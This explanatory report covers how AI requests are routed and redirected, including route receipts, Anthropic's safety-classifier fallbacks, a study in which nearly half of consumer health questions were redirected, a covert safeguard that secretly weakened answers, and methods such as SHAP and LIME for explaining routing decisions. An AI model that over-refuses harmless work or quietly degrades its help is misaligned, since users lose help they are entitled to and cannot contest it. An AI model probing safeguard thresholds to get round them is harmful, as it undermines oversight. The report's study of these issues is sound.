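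A trace of one message can miss a decision made several messages earlier. LiteLLM's gateway ignored the text of requests in the configuration described earlier, but LiteLLM now also offers an Auto-Router that classifies them. In one mode, the Auto-Router classifies a request only when the user asks something new, then applies that "standing decision" to the steps that follow. Someone investigating the fifth step would find no new score there and would need the trace of the first step, along with a conversation identifier linking the two.

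A log of only the final answer can omit the evidence behind a routing decision. *Automatic Model Routing and Why I Want a Say* (Markus Eisele, 2026) describes SWE-Router, a system for programming tasks in which a cheap model explores the problem before the router decides whether to call a stronger one. If the router calls the stronger model, that model starts again from the original request. Its answer therefore doesn't show the exploration, which added to the cost and informed the router's choice.

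Finally, operators often discard some of their traces. Snowflake, in announcing a tracing tool it has not yet released, says that AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, often using other software) produce longer traces than ordinary applications. To control the cost, teams often keep only a sample or drop some of the data. The shop would have to decide which traces to keep before the customer complained. If it kept one in ten at random, the refund ticket's trace would have a 90% chance of being missing. Keeping every trace that contains an error would not help, because a poor routing choice is not recorded as an error.

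### Route receipts

An operator that rents its router needs the provider to share part of the record. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) proposes a standard form for this, called a route receipt. It lists the facts of one routing decision without revealing the provider's method for making such decisions. OpenTelemetry's traces are mainly for the engineers who run a system, whereas a route receipt is meant to accompany the answer, so that a user can read it or an auditor can file it.

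Every receipt must have ten fields:

- the version of the form, an identifier for the receipt, an identifier for the request, and the time of the answer;
- whether the model name in the request was fixed, a moving alias or a router;
- whether a fallback occurred;
- whether a safety check intervened;
- the class of region that processed the request, such as one the user selected or a global pool;
- whether the answer was complete;
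- a list of redactions, meaning facts that the provider has left out.

The fallback field can record a reason from a fixed list, such as a rate limit, a provider error or a refusal on content grounds. "None" is also useful, because it rules out a fallback as the cause.

The redaction list is the most original part of the design. Schmalbach requires the provider to name each hidden field and give a reason, such as privacy, security or trade secrets, because a reader who sees a blank field cannot tell whether nothing happened or the provider is hiding something. The provider may also give the reason that nobody collected the fact, so the shop knows to stop asking for it.

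Optional fields record the requested model, the resolved model (the one that served the request), the service tier (the speed of service the customer paid for), the tools used, and whether the system cut the input short. It is odd that the requested and resolved models are optional, since they are central to Schmalbach's argument. A provider could issue a valid receipt that included neither.

His main example is a fictional company, Northstar, which summarises contracts with a model it calls "contract-pro-latest". After two months, a summary presents an obligation as unconditional although the contract contains an exception. The possible causes include a changed model, a fallback to a weaker one, a failed document search and a corrupted file. The receipt shows that no fallback occurred and that Northstar got the service tier it paid for. It also shows that the alias had resolved to a version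 dated 18 April, but Northstar had tested the 2 March version. The engineers then know to rerun the contract on the older version and check whether the search found the exception. The newer model turns out to be the cause. The receipt did not establish that, but it narrowed down the possible causes.

Different people would see different parts of a receipt:

| Reader | Sees | Does not see |
|---|---|---|
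| User | Short labels, such as "fallback occurred" or "search used" | Router scores, safety thresholds, names of infrastructure |
| Developer | Request identifier, resolved model or its class, completion status, broad reasons for fallbacks | Exact routing weights, pricing rules, provider contracts |
| Administrator | Fallback rates, tier changes, regions, signs of probing | Detail beyond broad classes of route, unless access controls are stricter |
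| Auditor | The full receipt where allowed, with the reasons for redactions | Whatever the rules on access still withhold |

The receipt for the refund ticket would show that a router handled the request, that no fallback or safety intervention occurred, and, if the provider filled in the optional field, that the small model answered. It would not include the 0.58 or the 0.60. Schmalbach intends the form to record "route facts, not explanations", and he deliberately excludes the router's private logic. A provider could put the score in a section reserved for its own additions, but the design doesn't require it to.

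### What eight platforms document

Schmalbach also read the public documentation of eight platforms, accessed on 29 April 2026, to see how much of a receipt already exists. Two of them, vLLM and SGLang, are programs for running models on one's own computers, and the other six are hosted services.

| Platform | Documented | Not found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Service tier, web searches, citations | Which version an alias stood for; a general fallback record |
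| Anthropic API | Service tier, web searches, usage | Resolved version; full fallback path |
| Amazon Bedrock | Service tier; model chosen by its prompt router | Region used for each request |
| Google Vertex AI and Gemini | Stable and "latest" names, routing settings | The route that served a request |
| Microsoft Foundry | Router modes, notices of model retirement | A route record for each answer |
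| OpenRouter | Routing settings; model used after a fallback | A single combined record |
| vLLM | Settings and logs, for whoever runs it | A portable record for each answer |
| SGLang | Settings and performance figures, for whoever runs it | A portable record for each answer |

Some platforms already report useful parts of a routing decision. OpenAI Priority customers may get Standard service if their traffic rises too fast. The response then lists the tier as "default", and OpenAI charges the Standard rate, so customers can tell afterwards that a request took the slower route. Amazon Bedrock's prompt router reports which model it picked. But no platform documented a single, portable record of the whole route behind an answer.

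The survey covers what companies had documented as of one spring day, and a provider may collect more than it documents. The tracing products from Grafana Labs and Snowflake help teams inspect systems they can already instrument, so they do not fill the gap.

The receipt is still one independent author's proposal. Schmalbach maintains the specification on his own website and states that it is not an independent standard and has no outside endorsement. He has not measured how often aliases change or fallbacks occur. He suggests that a researcher could start by sending the same questions to moving aliases for some months and logging which version responds, or by deliberately triggering rate limits and checking whether the customer can see the resulting fallback.

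### From a trace to a cause

The Northstar engineers had a good log and only a few possible causes to consider. In systems where many agents pass work to one another, engineers may not be able to find where things went wrong, even with a full log.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well three automated methods could use the log of a failed task to identify the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. They collected the logs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents worked together. Annotations on each log identified the correct agent and step.

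The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing. The researchers also tried OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, the leading reasoning models of the time, and judged neither good enough for practical use. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these percentages are a poor guide to what software can do today.

The gap between the two figures is probably more informative. Suppose the support desk used three agents. The first reads the customer's message and misses that she was in hospital, the second fetches the standard returns policy, and the third writes a polite refusal. The harm becomes visible in the refusal, but the agent that wrote it followed the policy it was given, and the agent that fetched the policy also did what it was asked. To find the fault, somebody has to notice that the first agent's summary leaves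 out the hospital stay, although that entry looks as normal as the others.

A single routing decision is easier to investigate than this. The trace of the two-model router contains only one choice, which can be found without software. Investigation gets harder with cascades and with systems like Fugu, where an answer passes through several models. Eisele says he is running experiments at IBM that link a programming assistant's activity to the information it had, so he can follow what it read, which claims it checked and where an assumption entered the conversation. A record like that would have helped with the missing hospital stay, because it would have shown the investigator that no agent after the first received that information.

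### Do traces produce paperwork without insight?

A sceptic could still doubt that traces are worth keeping, since Schmalbach concedes that a vendor could issue plenty of metadata and keep making poor routing choices.

For example, LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* compares two LiteLLM routers on three Gemini models of different prices. One scores each request's complexity by fixed rules, and the other, the Auto-Router, routes requests by their meaning. The test included a control that shuffled the choices at the same cost. At a saving of about 58%, the Auto-Router got 82 of 90 checkable answers right and the complexity router got 71. Only the Auto-Router did significantly better than the shuffled control.

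A trace from the complexity router would look excellent because anyone could read the rules that produced its score. But in LiteLLM's test, the score was not reliably better than chance at picking the right model. The test used a small set of questions, and LiteLLM was testing its own products, though it had no obvious motive to make one of them look bad.

The same benchmark is also the best reply to the sceptic. LiteLLM found the problem by comparing many routing choices with the quality of the answers, and nobody could have found it from one request, however detailed its trace. Operators can run a similar test on their own traffic with LiteLLM's shadow evaluation, which tries several router settings on the same sample of real requests without changing what any user receives. The support manager could use it to learn whether tickets like the refund request tend to go to the wrong model,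 which matters more to the next customer than an exact account of 0.58. So the objection holds against operators who store their traces but never compare them with results.

### Do they expose private data or trade secrets?

The refund ticket mentions a hospital stay. A trace that copied the message into every span would send that fact to the gateway and the monitoring company, where anyone with a login to either could read it.

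OpenTelemetry omits message text unless the operator opts in, and warns that the text is likely to contain personal information. TrueFoundry's gateway can remove requests and answers from the traces it exports while keeping the model, the delay and the token count. An investigator then has a score but not the message it was based on. The shop can avoid that problem by keeping the message only in the help desk and storing the ticket number in the trace, so that staff who are allowed to read the ticket can match it to the trace. It would have to do the same for the earlier conversation if the router reads that too.

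Removing the text does not remove all the risk. Schmalbach notes that even a receipt can contain sensitive details about a user or a company's operations. He does not say how long to keep a receipt and leaves that question for later work.

Providers have their own reasons to keep routing methods secret, since competitors could copy a scoring method and customers could learn which phrases get them the expensive model. Schmalbach proposes disclosing what happened but not the mechanism behind it. For example, a receipt can record that a fallback occurred because the first provider had hit a rate limit, without giving the limit.

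This works well for fallbacks, where the event is most of the explanation, but badly for a learned router, where the explanation is in the hidden numbers. The support manager learns nothing new from a receipt that reads "router chose small model". An auditor might get to see the score, but she has to write to the customer without it. The provider could tell her that the ticket fell just short of the threshold without giving either number. She would then know the decision was close, and could reasonably ask for the ticket to be rerun on the large model.

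## What can an operator say when a safety check redirects a request?

With a learned router, the support manager may get no reason for a decision. When a safety check redirects a request, she may get a reason, but it can be as short as the word "bio". A safety classifier runs the check. It is a smaller automated model that looks for restricted content in requests and answers and can block or redirect them. The provider doesn't share other details, such as how close the request was to the classifier's threshold.

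When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training a competing model on another model's answers). Suppose the shop now uses Fable 5.2, the November version, as its large model, and the customer attaches her hospital discharge letter, which describes an infection and its treatment, to the refund request. The biology classifier flags the request, and a different model writes the reply.

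### What happens when a classifier fires

The shop's software calls the model through Anthropic's API. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, describes what the software receives:

1. If a classifier fires, the API returns a refusal. This counts as a successful response, with "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. A classifier can also fire after the model has started writing.
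2. The refusal normally includes a policy category and a sentence of explanation, for example that the request "could enable cyber harm". Both are empty if the refusal fits no named category.
3. If the shop has switched on fallback, the API tries the same request on another model. The shop can name up to three models or let Anthropic choose.
4. The reply names the model that wrote it. A marker in the reply also shows which model declined, which one took over and the category of the refusal. A usage record lists every attempt.

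Anthropic's own apps retry the request with another model by default. They notify the user of the switch and label the reply with the model that wrote it. A business that builds its own support desk on the API has to write its own notice, or its customers won't learn of the switch.

The API can return five categories:

| Category | What the request might involve | Does Anthropic charge for a refusal before any output? |
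|---|---|---|
| cyber | Malware or attacks on software | No |
| bio | Dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Developing competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Getting the model to write out its internal reasoning | Yes |
| general_harms | Other areas of the usage policy | No |

Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger the cyber, bio, frontier_llm and general_harms categories. It charges for refusals in the three categories where it finds few false alarms, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the checks. If the discharge letter caused a false alarm, the shop would pay for the refusal and then for the reply.

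The classifiers also check text the customer never typed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists memory, files, web search results and content from connected services. At the support desk, the cause could be the discharge letter, or a safety sheet the shop's software looked up for a cleaning product. The response has a field for the category but none for the passage that set off the check. The manager can truthfully tell the customer that an automated biology check sent the ticket to another model. She can't say which text caused it, and she has no grounds for saying that the customer asked for something dangerous.

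### What the operator's own logs can miss

A refusal, like a poor routing choice, does not trigger error alerts. Anthropic therefore advises operators to count refusals and fallbacks separately and to investigate any difference between the two totals.

Later messages can be harder to explain than the first. For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends the rest of the conversation straight to the model that took over. These replies have no marker, because no model declined the requests. As with LiteLLM's Auto-Router, the manager has to go back to the message where the switch happened, which is the only one with a category.

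Operators may also disagree about what the API reports, because published descriptions of it conflict. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, publishes testing software called Inspect that logs these fallbacks. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, the API doesn't report the refusal category when a fallback model answers, but Anthropic's current guide shows the category in the marker. One of the two pages may describe an older version of the API, so an operator should check a real response before relying on either.

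UK AISI also warns that a refusal in a test typically scores zero, the same as a failed attempt. An operator who compares models by these scores could conclude that Fable is bad at a task that a classifier stopped it from doing.

### Which model takes over

In June, Anthropic sent all of Fable 5's fallbacks to Claude Opus 4.8, then its next most capable model. By August, it was sending biology fallbacks to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the same arrangement for the current version, with cybersecurity fallbacks going to Opus 4.8 and biology fallbacks going to Opus 5.

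The Opus models have classifiers too. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, and to Opus 5 for biology and the development of advanced language models. Opus 5 falls back only for cybersecurity. Both block attempts to extract their internal reasoning instead of falling back to another model.

An operator needs to know the date and the requested model to explain a switch. For example, "A biology check sent your question to Opus 5" would be correct for Fable 5.2 in November, but in Fable 5's first week, redirected biology questions went to Opus 4.8.

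### Half of a set of health questions

*Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Fable 5 redirected medical questions in its first days. The researchers used HealthSearchQA, a published set of 3,173 health questions of the kind people type into a search engine. Between 9 and 12 June, they entered the first 500 in alphabetical order into Claude's web interface, each once and in a new conversation. Two reviewers recorded whether a notice of the redirect appeared before the answer, and a third settled their 26 disagreements.

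Fable 5 sent 243 of the 500 questions (48.6%) to Opus 4.8. It started to answer the other 257, but a safety interruption cut off 21 of those answers. The researchers worry more about these 21, because the reader gets part of a medical answer without the qualification that usually follows.

The rate varied widely by topic:

| Topic | Questions | Sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 36 | 89% |
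| Reproductive health and pregnancy | 29 | 79% |
| Infectious disease | 50 | 68% |
| Ear, nose, throat or eyes | 33 | 27% |
| Mental and behavioural health | 19 | 26% |

Some of these groups are too small to rank reliably. The type of question also mattered. Fable 5 redirected 63% of questions about how serious a condition was or how it would develop, but only one of the 55 about diagnosis or treatment.

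Fable 5 redirected "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" but fully answered the same question about high blood pressure. The outcome can vary between attempts, and the researchers asked each question only once, so the difference may be partly chance. Still, a hospital offering Fable 5 to patients that week could have told a patient who asked about low blood pressure that a safety check had redirected her question, but not why the question about high blood pressure had passed.

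Even with 500 cases, the study could not establish what the classifier was responding to. The preprint, *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model* (2026), concluded that redirection followed disease vocabulary and question framing "rather than unsafe intent". The peer-reviewed version is more cautious. Questions about survival tend to name diseases, so the study cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the subject.

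The researchers also did not record whether Opus 4.8 answered the redirected questions, so a redirected patient may have received a good reply. Nobody independently judged whether the questions were harmless, though most look harmless. When the researchers gave the same 500 questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it answered 218 of the 243 that Fable 5 redirected but declined 70 of the 257 that Fable 5 kept. The two systems flagged largely different questions, so a flag from either one is weak evidence that anything is wrong with the question.

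Anthropic had said at launch that the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions. This is consistent with the study, because Anthropic's figure covers all sessions, including the many that have nothing to do with medicine. But a health service that relied on that figure would have badly underestimated how many of its patients' questions Fable 5 would redirect.

### Has the problem gone away?

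The high rate was partly deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to flag some requests it knows are probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. On 1 July, the company also added a classifier that flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

The biology check has since become narrower. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, described harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. The company expected far fewer fallbacks on everyday health questions, but requests in areas such as virology and toxicology would still go to Opus 5.

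Anthropic measured the 85% reduction across its own products, not on the 500 health questions. If the same reduction applied to those questions, the rate would fall from 48.6% to about 7%. Adiniaev and colleagues leave rerunning the questions on the updated system to a later study.

Fable 5.2 reduced blocks further. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

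These figures are all changes from an earlier rate, not the share of redirected tickets that are false alarms. The support manager would need to know that share before deciding how much weight to give a flag.

### The safeguard that users could not see

At launch, Anthropic also had a safeguard that gave users no explanation. It covered requests about developing advanced language models, such as how to build the systems that train them. Willison (2026) quotes the description from the system card, the safety document Anthropic published with Fable 5. The model would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make its answers less effective without telling users, by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or adjusting a small part of its weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and distillation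 were visible from the start.

An operator's logs would have looked normal, as with Anthropic's misrouted requests in 2025. An engineer who received a poor answer would reasonably have blamed the model or her own prompt.

Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Critics argued that a tool should either do what the user asks or make clear that it won't.

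Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those on cybersecurity and biology, and that the API would return a reason. In a statement that Willison reproduced, the company said it had hidden the safeguard so that it could release the model sooner with very few false alarms. It explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust enough takes time, whereas a hidden one can be narrower.

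This argument has some merit, since the visible biology check redirected nearly half of the health questions in the study. But users can report a visible false alarm or use another model. If they don't know about the safeguard, they can't do either and may act on the weakened answer.

### ChatGPT's switch for sensitive conversations

OpenAI had a similar dispute with its users in September 2025. Early that month, it announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. After users noticed the switching later in the month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that switching applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

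Many of the complaints came from subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model whose warm style they liked. They objected that they were paying for one model and getting another without clear notice or a way to opt out. Some also resented that the system treated an emotional message as a sign of trouble.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, though some safety switching remains for older models in Enterprise and education accounts.

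Anthropic sends a flagged request to a less capable model so that the user gets less help with something dangerous, while OpenAI wanted a more careful answer for someone who might be in distress. Fuller disclosure would carry a different risk in OpenAI's case. If an employer's log listed "acute distress" as the reason for a switch, an administrator would see a very private and possibly false claim about an employee.

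### How much should the provider disclose?

Operators have a strong reason to withhold exact scores and thresholds, because someone seeking help with a weapon could use a score to tell whether each attempt was getting closer to an answer. Anthropic says sophisticated actors already disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and precise feedback would make that easier.

An honest operator also loses fairly little by not seeing the score. If the manager learned that the discharge letter had scored 0.71 against a threshold of 0.70, she would know that the decision was close, but not what in the letter had produced the score, just as she couldn't explain the 0.58 from her own router.

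But a category alone doesn't let her contest a false alarm, because she can't argue that the letter was harmless unless she knows it was the cause. If the category is empty, she doesn't even know which policy to argue about.

Anthropic offers ways to object. Users of its apps can send feedback, and in a June statement quoted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, it directed API customers to an appeal form. Anthropic describes these reports as a way to tune the classifiers, which may help later customers but doesn't tell the manager why this ticket was redirected. Organisations whose legitimate work repeatedly triggers the checks can apply to verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. These programmes suit security firms and laboratories, but not a shop that had one refund request redirected.

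Providers could disclose more without publishing a threshold. For example, they could say whether the flagged text was in the user's message, a file or a search result. This would also give a hostile user some information, so a provider might tell only vetted operators. Providers could also publish the false-alarm rate for each category, which would reveal almost nothing about how to get a particular request through. The manager could then tell the customer how often the biology check redirects harmless messages, and decide whether to have a person answer those tickets.

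## Can the reason be recovered afterwards, by analysis or by asking the system?

When a decision trace holds a score but no reason for it, an analyst can still try to work out the reason later by changing the ticket to see whether the router's choice changes, or by tracing the computation inside the model. If a language model made the choice, the support manager can also ask it why. All of these methods give post-hoc explanations, so somebody has to check that they are faithful.

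A second ticket from the support desk makes the methods easier to compare. A premium customer sends a long message, and the router scores it 0.7, above the 0.6 threshold, so the ticket goes to the large model. The shop's accountant asks why the shop paid for the large model. Suppose the router uses only two factors, a long message and a premium customer, and an analyst can have it score every combination. A ticket with neither factor scores 0, a long message alone scores 0.2, a premium customer alone scores 0.1, and both together score 0.7.

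### Dividing the score between the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the score. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, bases its shares on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group earns among its members. The analyst adds the inputs one at a time, notes how much each one raises the score, and averages over every possible order:

share of input i = average over all orders of [score once i joins − score just before i joins]

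With two factors there are only two orders.

| Order | Long message adds | Premium customer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Long message first | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 | 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 |
| Premium customer first | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The shares add up to 0.7, as they should. The accountant might conclude that length was the main reason and premium status a smaller extra. But the ticket needed both. Without the premium account it would have scored 0.2, and without the length 0.1, so removing either factor would have sent it to the small model. Nothing in "0.4 and 0.3" shows this, because a router that works quite differently can produce the same shares:

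| | Neither | Long only | Premium only | Both | Share: long | Share: premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First router | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Second router | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

In the second router, either factor alone is enough to reach the threshold, so removing one changes nothing. Ending special treatment for premium customers would have saved the price of this answer with the first router but not with the second, even though the shares are identical for both.

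With real tickets, it is also unclear what it means for an input to be absent, since every message has some length. SHAP therefore fills in the missing inputs with values from other tickets, usually the training data, and the shares add up to the difference between this ticket's score and the average score. If the average ticket scored 0.45, the shares for the refund ticket, which scored 0.58, would add up to 0.13. The manager wanted to know about the 0.02 between the ticket's score and the threshold, but the calculation does not use the threshold.

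The number of combinations also doubles with each added input. Twenty inputs produce more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample.

### A simple formula for one neighbourhood

LIME, another common method, builds a local surrogate model, which is a simple formula that imitates the router for tickets close to the one in question. The analyst makes many altered copies of the ticket and has the router score them. The analyst then fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the scores, counting the closest copies most, and uses the sum's weights as the explanation.

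Suppose the fit counts only the premium customer's ticket and the two copies with one factor removed. For the first router, the formula is

score = −0.4 + 0.6 × (long) + 0.5 × (premium)

and for the second it is

score = 0.6 + 0.1 × (long) + 0 × (premium)

Unlike SHAP, this version of LIME distinguishes the two routers, because it measures only the effect of removing one factor. Its formulas fail for tickets that differ more from the one being explained. For a ticket with neither factor, they predict −0.4 for one router and 0.6 for the other, but both routers give 0.

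For the second router, SHAP gives premium status a share of 0.3 and LIME gives it a weight of zero. Both calculations are correct. SHAP divides up the whole rise from 0 to 0.7, while LIME estimates the effect of small changes to a ticket that already has both factors. An analyst who ran both without knowing this would have two conflicting explanations of one decision.

Methods for explaining AI decisions often disagree in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used these methods in their work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had seen explanations that disagreed. They worried most when the methods picked different top inputs, ranked them differently, or disagreed about whether an input counted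 for or against the outcome. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. These samples are small, but they consist of people who use the tools professionally, and a support manager without that training is unlikely to do better.

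Computer networks show the same pattern. *Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) compares SHAP with Trustee, a tool that copies a model as a decision tree, and finds that the two give conflicting explanations for most of the intrusion detectors tested.

Inputs that tend to occur together cause a separate problem. If premium customers usually write long messages, one training run might produce a router that relies on length, and another might produce an equally accurate one that relies on premium status. A ranking of inputs by importance must then either change when the provider retrains or be wrong for one of the routers. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with computer-checked proofs, shows that no method that orders every pair of inputs can avoid this. The "main reason" for routing a type of ticket may therefore change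 after retraining, even if the tickets still go to the same models.

### Is it safe to read an attribution as a prediction?

People usually want an attribution in order to know what would happen if something were different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, prove that a large family of methods cannot be trusted for this. The family has two defining properties:

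- **Completeness.** The shares add up to the difference between this case's score and the average score.
- **Linearity.** If the inputs do not interact, each input's share is what it would be if that input were considered alone.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the score's sensitivity along a path from a baseline case to the real one.

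In the proof, a user sees only the shares and must decide whether the score rises or falls when a given input increases. A coin toss would be right half the time in either case. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for reasonably flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, no rule for interpreting the shares is guaranteed to beat a coin toss.

The reason is that the shares depend partly on how the model treats cases far from this one. A flexible model can behave one way near the refund ticket and almost any way elsewhere. Two models can therefore have identical shares for the ticket even though a longer message raises the score in one and lowers it in the other. So a positive share doesn't show that more of the input would raise the score, and a share of zero doesn't show that the input is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study in which researchers took Shapley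 values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the trial's outcome.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so the shares may be more reliable for a particular router. If the score is just a weighted sum of the inputs, they do show which way each input pushes. But the researchers also report failures on average, in theory for a class of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. The theorem needs inputs that can take more than a few values. It would cover a word count but not the yes-or-no factors of the two routers above, although the arithmetic shows that those routers have the same problem.

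They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then querying the model repeatedly to find out. For questions like the accountant's, this can work better than the more elaborate attribution methods.

### Changing the ticket and trying again

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have changed the decision. With the first router, the ticket would have gone to the small model if either the message had been short or the customer had not been premium. With the second router, both changes would have been needed. An analyst finds this out by altering the ticket and running it again. With six factors, testing them one at a time takes six runs, testing every pair takes another 15, and testing every combination takes 64 including the original.

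The manager can do this with a rented router without seeing a score, as long as the response includes the name of the model that answered. She can resend the refund ticket without the sentence about the hospital, then without the sentence about the return period, and note which model answers each version, though the shop pays for each answer.

If the provider has changed the router since the original decision, the results apply only to the new version. A ticket cut so heavily that no customer could have written it may also get a strange score, which is little guide to how the router treats real messages. The refund ticket poses a more awkward problem because it missed the threshold by only 0.02. Many trivial changes might have moved it that far, such as a friendlier greeting or a second exclamation mark. An explanation such as "You would have got the large model if you had written 'Dear Sir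 or Madam'" could be true, but a customer would rightly find it insulting.

When an optimiser assigns the work, the analyst has to alter the batch and run the assignment again, for example with job 2 removed in the two-driver case.

### Copying the whole router as a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a choice. An analyst can train one to imitate a router and then read off the tree's path for any ticket. That path explains the tree's choice, but whether it also explains the router's depends first on how often the two agree, a measure called fidelity.

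Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, built a tool called Metis for people who run computer networks. In their view, such operators want to know which inputs lead to which actions, and have little use for a map of the artificial neurons. They copied the neural networks in two systems: Pensieve, which chooses the quality of the next piece of a streamed video, and AuTO, which schedules the flow of data in a data centre. Metis builds a copy in three steps:

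1. It runs the neural network and records each situation and the choice made. A tree in control would make mistakes and drift into situations missing from the record, so Metis lets the network take over at those points and adds its choices.
2. It gives more weight to situations where a bad choice is expensive, such as requesting a large piece of video when the player has almost nothing left to show.
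3. It prunes the tree to a size the operator chooses. The researchers allowed 200 end points for Pensieve and 2,000 for each of AuTO's two networks.

The Pensieve tree made the same choice as the network in 84.3% of cases, and the tree for one of AuTO's networks did so in 93.6%. The trees performed less than 2% worse than the networks when used in their place. Most of the disagreements therefore did viewers little harm, but in about one video decision in six, the tree chose differently from the network, so its path cannot explain that decision. LIME, which the researchers adapted to the same task, was less accurate.

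The tree was more useful for finding patterns in Pensieve's choices. Pensieve rarely used two of its six video quality levels, and the tree reproduced this. On a connection where one of those two levels was the best choice, Pensieve selected it only 0.4% of the time and otherwise switched between a lower level and one too high for the connection. After the researchers gave the tree extra examples of the two levels, it performed about 1% better on average than the original network.

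A tree doesn't suit software that plans routes across a whole network, so Metis instead scores each link in each route from 0 to 1 by how much choosing it affects the result. In one test, the software sent traffic from node 7 to node 12 through node 9, although a route through node 11 was just as short. The link to node 9 scored 0.878, and the traffic figures show that this choice mattered because the link from 11 to 12 was badly congested. The scores also help an operator who has to move traffic off its route. Leaving the route at a low-scoring link should add less delay than leaving it at a high-scoring one. This held in 72% of 750 comparisons, and another 19% came close.

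### A perfect copy with the wrong reason

Later tools raised the fidelity. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, which can copy any model that accepts queries. It builds many decision trees, keeps the one that agrees best with the rest, and shows the operator only the branches that handle the most cases. In seven case studies, fidelity was 0.99 or 1.00. Trustee measures fidelity on classification tasks by F1-score, which combines two kinds of error, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for Metis.

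One case study shows the risk of relying on fidelity alone. The model used the first 784 bytes of each sample to detect whether network traffic came from a VPN (an encrypted private connection), and its developers had reported accuracy close to 100%. Trustee copied it with a tree of three tests, each on a single byte, and the tree matched all of the model's decisions on the test data.

All the ordinary samples began with a block of addressing information that about 90% of the VPN samples lacked, so the three bytes held different information in the two groups. The tree relied on a difference that came from how the data was collected and had nothing to do with encryption.

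To check whether the model used those three bytes, the researchers then altered them in the VPN samples to resemble ordinary traffic. If the tree had described the model's method, the model would have got every VPN sample wrong, but its accuracy did not change. It had other shortcuts of the same kind, and its performance fell to about the level of a coin toss only when the researchers scrambled the first 128 bytes.

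The tree correctly showed that the model was taking shortcuts, which was well worth knowing. But its account of why the model acted as it did was incomplete, even though it agreed with the model every time. If the support desk had a copy that reproduced its router's decisions perfectly using only message length, the manager still couldn't tell a customer that length was the reason. She would first have to change the length of some tickets and see whether the router's decisions changed.

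### Copies since 2025

Copies are not always so faithful. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, copied a neural network that decides how to connect the parts of a power grid. A tree with 100 end points picked the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test situations, and agreement rose to 99.9% when they counted a match anywhere in the top three choices. A bigger copy can be both harder to read and less faithful. Their forest of 100 trees had about 190,000 questions and end points in total, too many for anyone to read, and it matched the network only 63.3% of the time. They think the forest blurred together inconsistent examples, because the network chooses partly at random.

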